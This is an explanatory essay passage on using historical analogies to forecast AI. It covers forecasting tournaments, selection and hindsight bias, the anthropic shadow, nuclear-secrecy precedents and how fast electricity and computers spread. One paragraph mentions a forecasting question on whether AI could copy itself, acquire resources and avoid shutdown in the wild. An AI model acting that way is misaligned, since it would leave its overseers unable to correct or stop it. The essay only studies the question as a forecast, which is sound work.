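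Part of the skeptics' outlook can now be checked against what happened. The Forecasting Research Institute had recruited the skeptics from a larger tournament it held in 2022 with 169 superforecasters and experts. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 tournament questions whose answers are now known. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes, and experts 24.6%. For gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

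The superforecasters' caution served them better on green technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, the experts' was $3.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a formula that assumed no change. The assumption that the world usually changes slowly is therefore a good starting point on average, but it was a bad one for AI benchmarks. Forecasters who applied it to both hydrogen costs and AI's performance in mathematics put two very different technologies in the same reference class.

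These scores don't settle the argument about catastrophe. They cover the 2022 tournament, not the 22 people in the later project, and the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk. Forecasters also don't always underestimate AI. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasters in a survey for 2025 were about right on benchmarks as a group, although they underestimated revenue growth.

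### Views of history in the AI debate

Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that the wider debate about AI depends more on beliefs about history than on technical knowledge. They call people who expect AI to change society profoundly "transformationalists", and people who doubt it "skeptics", a looser group than the forecasters of the same name. Strong transformationalists think the change is inevitable, while weak ones think it is likely. Strong skeptics doubt that anyone can usefully predict technology over the long term, while weak ones make such predictions and expect slower growth. The two camps disagree about whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone should forecast, and whether technical progress accelerates, stays steady or stalls.

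The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis have long disagreed about how to classify technological progress. Modis supplied much of the data for Kurzweil's case that progress is exponential, but he thinks the same data show the middle of an S-curve, which rises steeply and then flattens. The two curves look alike until the flattening begins, so the data alone can't show which is right. Each man has to decide whether the history of technology belongs with processes that run into limits, such as the growth of animal populations.

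Both approaches have a poor record when people apply one curve to everything. In 1904, the American historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling of coal output, and he later predicted that the pace of progress would approach infinity by 2025. Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use in the early 2000s and expected it to level off at about 72%, but it is now around 92% in the United States.

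Fisher and Severini go too far when they add that answers to their three questions are "not liable to scientific proof". Modis's internet forecast was clearly wrong. Long-run views are hard to test because their holders seldom attach dates to them, which forecasters can fix.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between 2018 and 2026, and compared optimists with pessimists to find the points on which they disagree. On existential risk, 40% of the basic disagreements were about causal claims, 26% about forecasts and 11% about values. On jobs, forecasts alone made up 48%, and the central dispute was "continuity versus rupture". Optimists expect new jobs to replace old ones as they have before, while some pessimists think this pattern will fail because AI takes over thinking itself.

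One pairing from Koçak and colleagues shows a dispute over a reference class. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the danger is overstated, said that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies. In a separate episode, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligent AI permanently, said in effect that this pattern depends on surviving the first failure. In the terms used for single analogies, the chance to recover is a supporting condition of LeCun's lesson, and the two men disagree about whether AI provides it. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why their speakers believe what they do, and a guest who had picked a precedent to suit a conclusion would still present it as a belief about causes.

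### Telling motive from prior knowledge

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, a co-author of the 2023 collaboration, had studied this problem in experts on world politics. In work collected in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he asked specialists how history might have gone differently. Conservatives tended to reject the idea that the Soviet Union could have softened decades earlier under a leader other than Stalin, while liberals found it more plausible. Each group was defending its general view of the Soviet system.

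Tetlock also asked experts to imagine that researchers had found new evidence in the Kremlin archives, and he varied whether the discovery fitted an expert's outlook. Experts found more fault with the research when they disliked its result, even though the methods were the same in both cases.

Some of this is probably bias, but a double standard can be reasonable. A physicist should check the apparatus more carefully after reading that a stone fell upwards than after reading that it fell down. A biologist who knows how island birds died out may think of species first when someone mentions superintelligent AI, and an economist may think of electricity, as Narayanan and Kapoor do. These choices follow from what people know, whereas a motivated choice follows from the conclusion a person wants, perhaps because their job, friends or reputation depends on it. Views and precedents will go together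 in both cases, so we can't infer motive from that correlation.

Experiments can separate motive from prior knowledge by assigning the motive at random. In the 1990s the economist Linda Babcock and colleagues gave pairs of people the papers from a real lawsuit, told each which side they represented, and paid them for guessing the judge's award correctly. Those playing the plaintiff guessed much higher than those playing the defendant. When people learned their side only after reading the papers, the gap shrank by more than half. Prior knowledge can't explain this, because the researchers assigned sides at random. Researchers could run a similar experiment on AI by telling some participants before they read a set of historical cases, and others only afterwards, that they will have to argue for strict rules.

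Outside the laboratory, forecasters can choose a class before anyone has counted the outcomes in it, so they can't choose it for the number it gives. They can also say in advance what would change their minds. Participants in the 2023 collaboration did this for questions that would be settled by 2030. One was whether evaluators would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown in the wild. The concerned group said that a negative answer would make them less worried, and skeptics said that a positive one would make them more worried. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that, for a typical pair of opponents, the answer would on average close only 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap. If either group doesn't change its view at all after the answer is known, or adopts a new reference class to justify not changing it, prior knowledge will be a much less convincing explanation.

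## Selection bias and the comparison of historical cases

Choosing a reference class before counting the outcomes prevents one kind of cheating, but much writing about technology chooses cases by their outcomes. Authors who want to explain why technologies go wrong usually start with ones that did, such as asbestos, thalidomide and leaded petrol. Political scientists call this selecting on the outcome. Researchers who study only cases that ended one way cannot tell what set those cases apart from the rest.

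An invented example shows why. Suppose that 100 new technologies drew warnings and that 10 of them proved disastrous.

| | Proved disastrous | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry dismissed the warnings | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Industry took them seriously | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Industry dismissed the warnings about 80% of the technologies that ended in disaster (8 of 10) and 80% of those that did not (72 of 90). The chance of disaster was therefore 10% whether industry dismissed the warnings (8 in 80) or listened (2 in 20). Someone who read a book about only the ten disasters would see that industry had dismissed the warnings in eight of them, and would probably conclude that dismissal predicts disaster.

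Now suppose industry had dismissed only 36 of the other 90 warnings. The chance of disaster would be 18% after a dismissal and 4% otherwise, so dismissal would be a bad sign. The book about disasters would not change, because it leaves out those 90 warnings. Tobacco and asbestos companies' denials that their products were dangerous are therefore little evidence about AI companies that play down risks, unless somebody also counts how often companies denied dangers that turned out not to exist.

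Even the full table covers only technologies that drew warnings, so it omits harmful ones that did not. Chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, seemed safe for more than forty years.

### Labour repression and economic growth

In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990), the political scientist Barbara Geddes found this mistake in well-regarded research. Scholars trying to explain fast growth in developing countries usually studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments had tightly controlled workers, so many scholars concluded that repressing labour helps growth.

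Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on labour repression and compared the scores with each country's growth in income per person from 1960 to 1982. Within East Asia, repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. In a wider sample that included slow-growing countries, it accounted for 7%, and the countries with more repression grew slightly more slowly. She didn't claim to have disproved the theory that repression helps growth, because a comparison that allowed for other influences might still reveal an effect.

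The East Asian result is more instructive because specialists had picked those countries by region, not by growth rate. Average growth there was 5.2% a year, compared with 1.0% in Africa, so choosing the region also meant choosing fast-growing countries. Histories of technology can have the same bias. If governments tend to regulate after disasters, a researcher who studies only regulated technologies has mostly chosen ones that caused disasters.

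The date a study ends can also have this effect. The economist Albert Hirschman argued that Chile's rival social groups would eventually learn to control inflation. His figures ended in 1961, after inflation had fallen from 33% to 5% and then risen to 10%. Geddes extended the series to 1972 and found no sign of such learning. A history of nuclear power that ended in 1978, the year before the accident at Three Mile Island, would have a similar problem.

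Studies of disasters are still useful. Geddes thinks they are ideal for working out how something happened and for suggesting possible causes, but testing those causes requires cases that ended differently.

### Survivors, vivid cases and hindsight

Survivorship bias arises when cases disappear before anyone starts looking. People who admire the quality of 1950s refrigerators are judging by the few that still work, because owners scrapped the bad ones long ago. A researcher can correct selection on the outcome by adding the cases left out, but cases that have disappeared may have left no record.

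Availability bias is a fault of memory in which people judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall examples or imagine it happening. The Chernobyl accident comes to mind more easily than deaths from coal smoke, although coal smoke has killed far more people. The records exist in such cases, and looking them up usually corrects the error.

Researching a historical case can make hindsight bias worse, because the records include the outcome. After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, engineers' worries about its rubber seals in cold weather looked like an obvious reason to cancel the launch. Managers had heard those worries the night before the launch, but they didn't know then which of the shuttle's many risks would matter.

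Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003) measured how being told an outcome changes the probability people give it. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probabilities of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence reporting one of the outcomes as the true one, and for three of them the report was false. The group that read only the passage gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%, compared with 57.2% among students told that the British had won. False reports also raised the estimates. Students told that the Gurkhas had won gave that outcome 38.4%, compared with 21.3% in the group that read only the passage.

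Across 24 such comparisons, using this war, a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases, students who were told an outcome rated it 10.8 percentage points more likely, on average, than students who were not. Fischhoff then told other students the outcome but asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it, and they still rated it 9.2 points more likely.

He also asked students to rate how much each fact in the passage had mattered, on a seven-point scale. One fact was that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who believed the British had won rated it 5.78, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11. This is a serious problem for anyone drawing historical analogies, since a historian who knows how a case ended may pick out supporting conditions because they fit the ending.

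Attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and only a small effect (0.12) when they pooled all their comparisons. The size of the effect in this task is therefore uncertain, but *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports evidence for the bias itself from many experimental and real-world settings.

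The same review reports that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, but helping them reconstruct how things looked at the time might reduce it. Historians can do this by reading documents written before the outcome and listing what people then knew and what they only presumed, as Neustadt and May recommended to officials.

### Collections of foolish fears

Selection can also make technology look safer than it is. Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* begins with Elon Musk's warning that AI is "summoning the demon". It groups him with a vicar who feared that printing would destroy the faith, an Ohio school board that called the railway a device of Satan, and Baltimore clergy who blamed the telegraph on the devil.

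All these people belong in the "Did not" column of the invented table. A collection drawn only from that column would suggest that warnings never come true, and a book about disasters would suggest that they always do, whereas 10% of the warnings in the table came true. The Brookings collection omits Alice Hamilton, a physician who warned in 1925 that leaded petrol would poison the public. Brookings accepts that most inventions have done harm as well as good, and it recommends regulating AI's effects, but it still invites readers to discount fears about AI based on a list that leaves out everyone who was right.

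*The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) handles similar material much more carefully. In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston concluded that more than half of the hundreds of children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. Adults have had similar fears about novels, comic books, television, video games and social media. Orben argues that researchers start from scratch with each new technology, and that a panic usually ends when people begin to worry about a newer one.

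If parents stopped worrying about television because video games had arrived, the end of the worry doesn't show that television was harmless, though people often infer that it does. Orben's main examples are also all media that adults thought would harm children, so they offer little evidence about fears of chemicals or weapons, or of AI systems that act on their own. She expects harmful technologies to arrive sooner or later and wants researchers to spot them quickly. In a later report in *Science*, described by the University of Cambridge, she and a colleague argue that research on digital harms is too slow for governments to hold technology companies to account.

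### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that the historical record makes deadly catastrophes look rarer than they are, because nobody would survive to record human extinction. They focus mainly on natural hazards, such as asteroid impacts and huge volcanic eruptions, whose frequency scientists estimate from traces on Earth.

Let P be the chance that such an eruption happened in some past period, and Q the chance that humanity survives one. People who are alive afterwards have one of two histories behind them. Either no eruption happened, which has probability 1 − P, or one happened and humanity survived, which has probability PQ. The chance that survivors will find an eruption in their past is therefore:

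PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, this comes to 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. Imagine 200 planets like the Earth. An eruption happens on 100 of them, and people survive on 10 of those. That leaves 110 planets with people to study the rocks, and those people would find evidence of an eruption on only 10. Survivors who took 9% as the true risk would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. The error grows as the catastrophe becomes deadlier, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history can give no confidence about events that would certainly kill everyone.

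The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) replies in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that survival is evidence that catastrophes are rare, because people are more likely to survive where they are rare. This evidence lowers the estimate of how often catastrophes occur by as much as the missing cases raise it.

A small calculation shows that the two effects cancel. Suppose survivors think that P is either 50% or 10%, and they find one eruption in their past. The chance of an eruption that humanity survives is 5% if P is 50%, and 1% if P is 10%, so the discovery favours the higher figure by five to one. An observer safe on Mars would have a 50% or 10% chance of seeing an eruption, which is also a ratio of five to one. Q reduces both of the survivors' figures by the same proportion, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The chance of no eruption is 50% or 90% respectively, for both the survivors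 and the observer on Mars.

Thomas disagrees with Ćirković and colleagues about whether people may treat their own existence as evidence. He compares two studies of diet. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns nothing from the fact that they have all avoided fatal heart attacks for a century. If the researcher had chosen ten people at random when they were young, and all ten had reached 100, that would be good evidence for the diet. Ćirković and colleagues treat humanity like the centenarians. Thomas thinks that neither study matches our position exactly, but that our existence is evidence in the same way as survival in the second study, and the arithmetic seems to support this.

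If so, the fact that no earlier technology has wiped out humanity is some evidence that such technologies rarely do. It's evidence about AI only if AI belongs in the same class.

### Methods for comparing a few cases

Nobody has complete data on 100 technologies, so researchers usually compare a few cases in depth. John Stuart Mill described the basic methods in 1843. In the method of agreement, a researcher takes several cases with the same outcome and looks for the only feature they share. A book about disasters uses this method. In the method of difference, the researcher takes two cases with different outcomes that are alike in every other way except one.

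Sekhon (2004) points out in *Quality Meets Quantity* that Mill's methods work only if the outcome has a single possible cause, the cause always produces it, and there is no measurement error. The history of technology meets none of these conditions. Mill knew about these limits and mocked people who used his methods on the affairs of nations. For messier subjects he recommended comparing rates. Westerly winds blow about twice as often as easterly ones in England, he wrote, so rain should come about twice as often with a west wind by chance alone, and needs explaining if it comes more often than that.

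Even a careful critic can make a mistake by forgetting to compare rates. The sociologist Theda Skocpol had argued from the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions that foreign military threats help to cause revolutions. Geddes objected that Skocpol had chosen countries that had revolutions, and tested the idea on Latin America. She found seven heavy defeats in war with no revolution afterwards, two revolutions without a recent defeat, and only one defeat, Bolivia's in 1935, that was followed by a revolution. These findings seemed to count against Skocpol's argument.

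Sekhon calculated the rates from Geddes's cases. A revolution followed one defeat in eight, but occurred in only about one in eighteen of the twenty-year periods without a defeat. If Skocpol meant that threats make revolution more likely, the figures slightly support her, though three revolutions are too few to settle the question. Arguments about AI often confuse claims about what always happens with claims about what usually happens. One general-purpose technology that spread in five years would refute the claim that such technologies always take decades to spread, but not the claim that they usually do.

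In a 2005 textbook, the political scientists Alexander George and Andrew Bennett recommended structured, focused comparison, in which researchers apply one list of questions to every case and examine only the parts of each case that bear on their theory. For dangerous technologies, the list might include who saw the danger, who could have stopped the work, and how quickly rivals caught up. Asking the same questions about every case prevents a researcher from looking for corporate denial only where something went wrong. Researchers must still choose which cases to study, and in simulations by Pluemper, Troeger and Neumayer (2019), some rules for choosing cases led to valid conclusions about causes far more reliably than others.

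A single case can be informative if the researcher picks one where a theory ought to do especially well or badly. A theory loses credibility if it fails in a most-likely case, where conditions favoured it, and gains credibility if it succeeds in a least-likely case, where conditions were against it. Seawright and Gerring (2008), in *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research*, observe that other cases often play an informal part in the analysis of a single one. The labels are the weak point of this method because calling a case "most likely" relies on such informal, perhaps unwritten, comparisons.

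Process tracing means following the steps between a supposed cause and its outcome within one case, and checking whether each step left the evidence it should have. If a warning changed a government's policy, for instance, somebody in that government should have read it before the policy changed. Done well, process tracing can show that a cause operated in one case, but not how often it operates in general.

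### Atomic secrecy

AI researchers have used the early history of the atomic bomb to ask whether secrecy could make a dangerous technology safer. The Hungarian physicist Leó Szilárd saw the danger years before anyone had built a bomb, and in 2015 Katja Grace asked what he had achieved by acting so early. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), she judged that his efforts to alert policymakers and to persuade physicists to keep fission research secret had limited or ambiguous success at best. The secrecy probably contributed to later censorship, and it made physicists more aware of where their research could lead.

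Szilárd's case shows that acting early can have some effect, but not how often it works. People remember Szilárd because he was right. A fair estimate of the value of early warnings would also have to include people who warned early of dangers that never came, and they are much harder to find.

Process tracing can reveal more about the effects of the secrecy. In 1940 Szilárd and Enrico Fermi held back measurements showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists, relying on a flawed measurement of their own, turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Withholding the results may therefore have slowed Germany down, although historians dispute how much the graphite error mattered. Secrecy had the opposite effect on the Soviet Union. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin urging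 him to build a bomb.

In 2022, Toby Ord used the Manhattan Project to test a plan for AI in which developers would leave most safety work until just before they built very powerful systems. The plan would require a secure lead over rivals. Hatz reports that Ord documented how Soviet spies got through the project's security. Ord concluded that even with precautions like those at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, key ideas would leak at a similar rate, so rivals would stay close behind and leave little time for safety research.

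This is persuasive as a most-likely case. Los Alamos was an isolated military site in wartime, with guards and censored mail, and secrets still got out. That should worry anyone whose plan depends on strict security to keep an AI breakthrough secret. The "similar rate" is much less certain, because it comes from one programme and one rival. Some of the scientists who passed secrets to Moscow sympathised with the Soviet Union, then an American ally. Germany had no comparable source at Los Alamos and learned little. An account that follows only the leaks to Moscow selects on the outcome within a single case. Political sympathy looks like a supporting condition of Ord's lesson, so applying the lesson to AI depends on whether something else, such as hacking or staff who move to a competitor, would have the same effect.

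### The Baruch Plan and safety cooperation

Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe also discuss secrecy in their 2021 study of attempts to put atomic energy under international control. Their evidence, as Hatz describes it, runs from 1944 to 1951. It includes the physicist Niels Bohr's appeals to Churchill and Roosevelt, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, and the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in 1946. Under these proposals, nations would have handed the technology to an international body that controlled the raw materials and ran all dangerous nuclear work.

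Zaidi and Dafoe found that the shock of the bomb and the sense of crisis made great powers seriously discuss ideas that would normally seem naive. Support then faded because of Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, domestic politics and excessive secrecy. They think the secrecy damaged both trust and clear thinking inside governments.

The American government considered giving up control of the atomic bomb, and this one case is enough to show that a government might consider giving up control of a powerful technology. AI may not create a similar opportunity. The bomb had already destroyed two cities, and AI may never cause a single event that frightens every government at once.

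The reasons for the failure are harder to establish. All four were present together, so Mill's methods can't separate them. In another study in Hatz's review, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and warn that AI proposals that lock in one country's lead will look unfair to its rivals. That is plausible, but Stalin had already ordered an urgent bomb programme in August 1945. If he would have refused any terms, a fairer plan would have failed too. Soviet records of how officials discussed the proposal are better evidence on this than any list of similarities between 1946 and today.

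Jeffrey Ding's 2024 study has a stronger design than those of Grace, Ord, or Zaidi and Dafoe, because it compares failures with successes. Ding examined American cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China to find out what allows rival countries to help each other with nuclear safety. Hatz reports that the outcome depended on the complexity of the technology and the level of trust. Sharing information about complex safety systems required close technical cooperation and a great deal of trust, since each side risked exposing sensitive information. Ding applies this to proposals for an AI version of permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon.

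The study still has only a few cases, and the United States is a party to all of them. Trust is also easy to misjudge in hindsight, because anyone who knows that cooperation broke down will find signs of suspicion in the record. In a fairer test, researchers would rate trust from documents written before each attempt, without knowing how it ended. The lesson for AI also depends on whether a developer can explain a safety method to a rival without revealing how to build a more capable model. Where that is possible, one of the main obstacles in the nuclear cases would be missing.

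## General-purpose technologies and how fast they spread

People who expect AI to change the economy slowly often point to electricity, and economic historians know enough about how American factories adopted it to test the comparison. Economists class electricity, steam power and computing as general-purpose technologies, using three criteria that Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out in 1995: the technology is widely used, it keeps improving, and it helps other sectors innovate.

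AI easily meets the improvement criterion. In May 2026, for example, Google reported that a team of AI agents had written an operating system for $916.92. Narayanan and colleagues objected that the instructions ran to many thousands of lines and that students often write simple operating systems. But they accepted that agents can now work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

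AI has also reached most sectors, but unevenly. In a US Census Bureau survey in the summer of 2025, about a quarter of firms in the information sector used it to produce goods or services, compared with roughly one in forty hotels and restaurants. Its use can also be shallow. Most American doctors say they use AI, but, according to the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, this includes software that types up dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023.

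The evidence on invention is more recent. In June 2025 *Nature Medicine* published a trial of rentosertib, a drug for a lung disease, in 71 patients. The company Insilico Medicine had used AI both to find the drug's biological target and to design the molecule. The results were promising, but the trial was too small to establish that the drug works.

AI probably qualifies as a general-purpose technology, but we can infer little from that about how fast it will spread. The economic historians David and Wright worried in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999) that the concept was "getting out of hand", because economists had applied it to everything from waterwheels to lasers.

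### How factories took up the electric motor

In 1990 Paul David compared the computer with the dynamo, an electric generator, to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity. Devine had already reconstructed how American factories electrified in *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), using engineers' reports from the time.

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, even when workers were using only a few machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if the work called for a different order.

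Factories began using electric motors in about 1883, a year after Thomas Edison started selling electricity. At first owners replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. One motor in a Connecticut textile mill drove 1,200 looms this way.

In the 1890s some factory owners divided their machines into groups and gave each group its own electric motor and a short shaft. They could then put workshops in separate wings and shut down one department while another kept working. This arrangement, called group drive, remained common through the First World War.

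The last step was unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. Without overhead shafts, owners could arrange machines in the order the work was done, move materials by crane and build lighter, single-storey factories. A few manufacturers did this before 1900, but the large shift came in the 1920s.

| Year | Electric motors' share of power for machinery | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
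|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | Just over 50% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour rose by 28% in the twenty years to 1919 and by 72% in the next ten. Output per unit of capital fell for decades and then recovered sharply.

Energy savings were a small part of the benefit of electric drive in factories. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel made up only 0.5 to 3% of production costs, so the saving was less than 1% of total costs. Reorganising the factory was worth far more. An engineering professor reported in 1901 that electric drive often raised output by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. The superintendent of a locomotive works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power.

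Engineers were publishing these gains by 1901, so ignorance can't fully explain why most factories waited another twenty years. David and Wright attribute much of the delay to existing factories, which were built around shafts, still worked, and were unprofitable to tear down. Electricity was also expensive until about 1914 to 1917, when large regional utilities brought the price down. Before then, many manufacturers who wanted it had to generate their own. Unit drive also needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its machine's heaviest load.

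Electricity wasn't the only cause of the 1920s boom either. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages, relative to other prices, rose to 50–70% above their level a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired and kept workers longer. David and Wright think that electrification and these changes in the labor market reinforced each other, which makes it hard to say how much of the gain would have come from electricity alone.

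### Steam, computers and the J-curve

Steam took even longer to raise productivity after James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts calculated in 2004 that steam added only 0.01 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth between 1760 and 1800, and 0.02 points between 1800 and 1830. Its contribution rose to 0.20 points in the next two decades and peaked at 0.41 between 1850 and 1870, about a century after Watt's patent.

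Steam and electricity both spread slowly, but for different reasons. Watt's engines burned a lot of coal, so factory owners in 1800 were mostly right to keep their waterwheels. Steam became cheap enough for wide use only when engineers developed better high-pressure engines in the middle of the nineteenth century. Steam is therefore evidence that immature technologies spread slowly, while electricity is better evidence that organisations adapt slowly. Rapid technical progress in AI would shorten the first kind of delay but might not shorten the second.

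Computers seemed to repeat the pattern. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". American labour productivity grew by about 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1995, then by almost 3% a year for roughly a decade, before slowing again. Crafts thought people had expected too much. He estimated that computing and communications technology added roughly 0.7 percentage points a year to American growth even between 1974 and 1990, more than steam had added at its peak.

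Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson (2021) offered another explanation, the productivity J-curve. Firms that adopt a general-purpose technology spend heavily on new procedures, training and software. Statisticians count the cost of this work but mostly omit what it produces.

Suppose 100 workers make 100 chairs a day, and the owner moves ten of them to redesigning the factory. The others make 90 chairs, so measured output per worker falls by 10%, although the firm is also producing a design. Later the redesigned factory makes 130 chairs with the same 100 workers. Measured productivity rises by 44% from its low point, but the factory makes only 30% more chairs than before, and part of that gain is a return on the design work. Official figures therefore understate productivity growth at first and overstate it later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that, after correcting for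 unmeasured computer-related investment, American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figures showed.

There is some evidence of the same dip with AI. Kristina McElheran and colleagues reported in 2025 that American manufacturers' productivity fell by 1.33 percentage points in the short run after they adopted AI. The data end in 2021, so they cover industrial systems and not chatbots.

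The J-curve is hard to use for forecasting because a technology that will never produce gains also starts with only costs. The journalist Derek Thompson found in 2026 that American economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment was still rising in jobs that had looked vulnerable, such as radiology. This is consistent with either a small change or the slow start of a large one.

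### The argument for decades

Narayanan and Kapoor draw on this history in *AI as Normal Technology*. Their case for slow economic effects has four premises:

1. AI affects the economy through a sequence of stages. Researchers invent methods, developers turn them into products, people and firms decide to use the products, and finally habits, organisations and laws change.
2. Every stage has a speed limit. A model that usually gives the right answer may still be too unreliable for a product, for instance, and a firm may need years to change how it works.
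3. The most important limits lie outside the technology, so a more capable model doesn't remove them.
4. People and organisations adapted slowly to earlier general-purpose technologies and will adapt slowly to AI.

Wladawsky-Berger (2025) treats the last premise as central to the argument. AI researchers seem to accept something similar. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a 2023 survey in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires firms to deploy the machines.

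History supports the second premise well but the third less well, because better engines ended much of steam's delay and cheaper power helped end electricity's. Narayanan and Kapoor's favourite statistic on AI has the same problem, because a better product raised the figure. O'Reilly reports that on a given day before August 2025, under 1% of free ChatGPT users and under 7% of paying ones used "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. Part of the barrier was a confusing menu, which OpenAI removed when it released GPT-5, which chose the type of model automatically. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reported that the shares had risen to 7% and 24%.

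Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that choosing a model is the easy part of adapting, because a hospital that updates its software still needs approval for a new drug.

### Can AI do the adapting?

An electric motor couldn't redesign a factory, but AI can write the software that connects it to a firm's records, draft new procedures and train staff to follow them. *AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, 2026) goes further, saying that nobody has explained why AI could not do everything a person can, including managing other AIs. When AI lacks a skill, developers can pay people to record themselves using that skill and train the next model on the recordings.

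That last suggestion also challenges a less obvious part of the normal-technology argument. *Lab vs. Life* points out that Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress in many fields to depend on feedback from real use, as it has for self-driving cars. The robotaxi company Waymo discovered only after deployment that its idle cars honked at each other all night in a shared car park. If recordings and simulations can replace much of this experience, developers won't have to wait for customers to find faults.

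Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many bottlenecks have causes other than a shortage of intelligent work. American air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the harm from the delay is obvious. They argue that competitors in law and scientific research will use AI to produce more documents and papers, and that much of the extra effort will cancel out. For example, two companies that can both draft legal motions in minutes may spend longer in court.

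This is a good answer where a regulator, a union or a court must give consent. It's less convincing in a lightly regulated business where a new firm can start from scratch. In the 1890s a new factory still needed land, a building and machines, so entrants replaced old plants slowly. A new accounting or software company designed around AI agents needs much less, and it has no existing routines to change. Customers may leave established firms that adapt slowly.

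The dispute also depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's position on this has changed. In 2025 they barely discussed it, although they conceded in a footnote that achieving it would make their thesis more likely to be wrong. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), Narayanan defended the framework as valid "unless and until" something like self-improvement breaks the link with the past. He still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everybody out of work.

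In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation whose work will include measuring progress towards AI self-improvement. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected research papers that leading AI agents had produced. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge rapid progress on tasks whose answers are easy to check, and plan to repeat the tests regularly as models improve.

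Kapoor and colleagues also want to remove some of the bottlenecks. They ask, for example, how governments could speed up drug testing, perhaps by replacing some trials with computer simulations. That is sensible policy, but it makes the forecast less certain, because the estimate of "decades" partly depends on institutions not reforming. If their proposals succeed, AI would spread faster than we would expect from the history of electricity.

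### Users, hours and firms

Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn (2010) estimated how long 15 technologies took to reach 166 countries between 1820 and 2003. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The lag was shorter for newer technologies, falling from over a century for steamships and motor ships to less than ten years for the internet.

The lag between AI's invention and its arrival depends on which date is used for its invention. If AI arrived in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and people in many countries could use it at once, the lag is five years counting from 2017, when researchers introduced the network design behind today's language models, or 66 years counting from 1956, when the field began.

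Surveys by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming avoid some of this by starting from the first mass-market product. Their comparison of American adults makes generative AI (AI that produces text, images and other content) look very fast:

| Technology | Starting point | Share using it about three years later |
|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | IBM PC, 1981 | 20% |
| Internet | Opening to commercial traffic, 1995 | 30% |
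| Generative AI | ChatGPT, 2022 | 55% |

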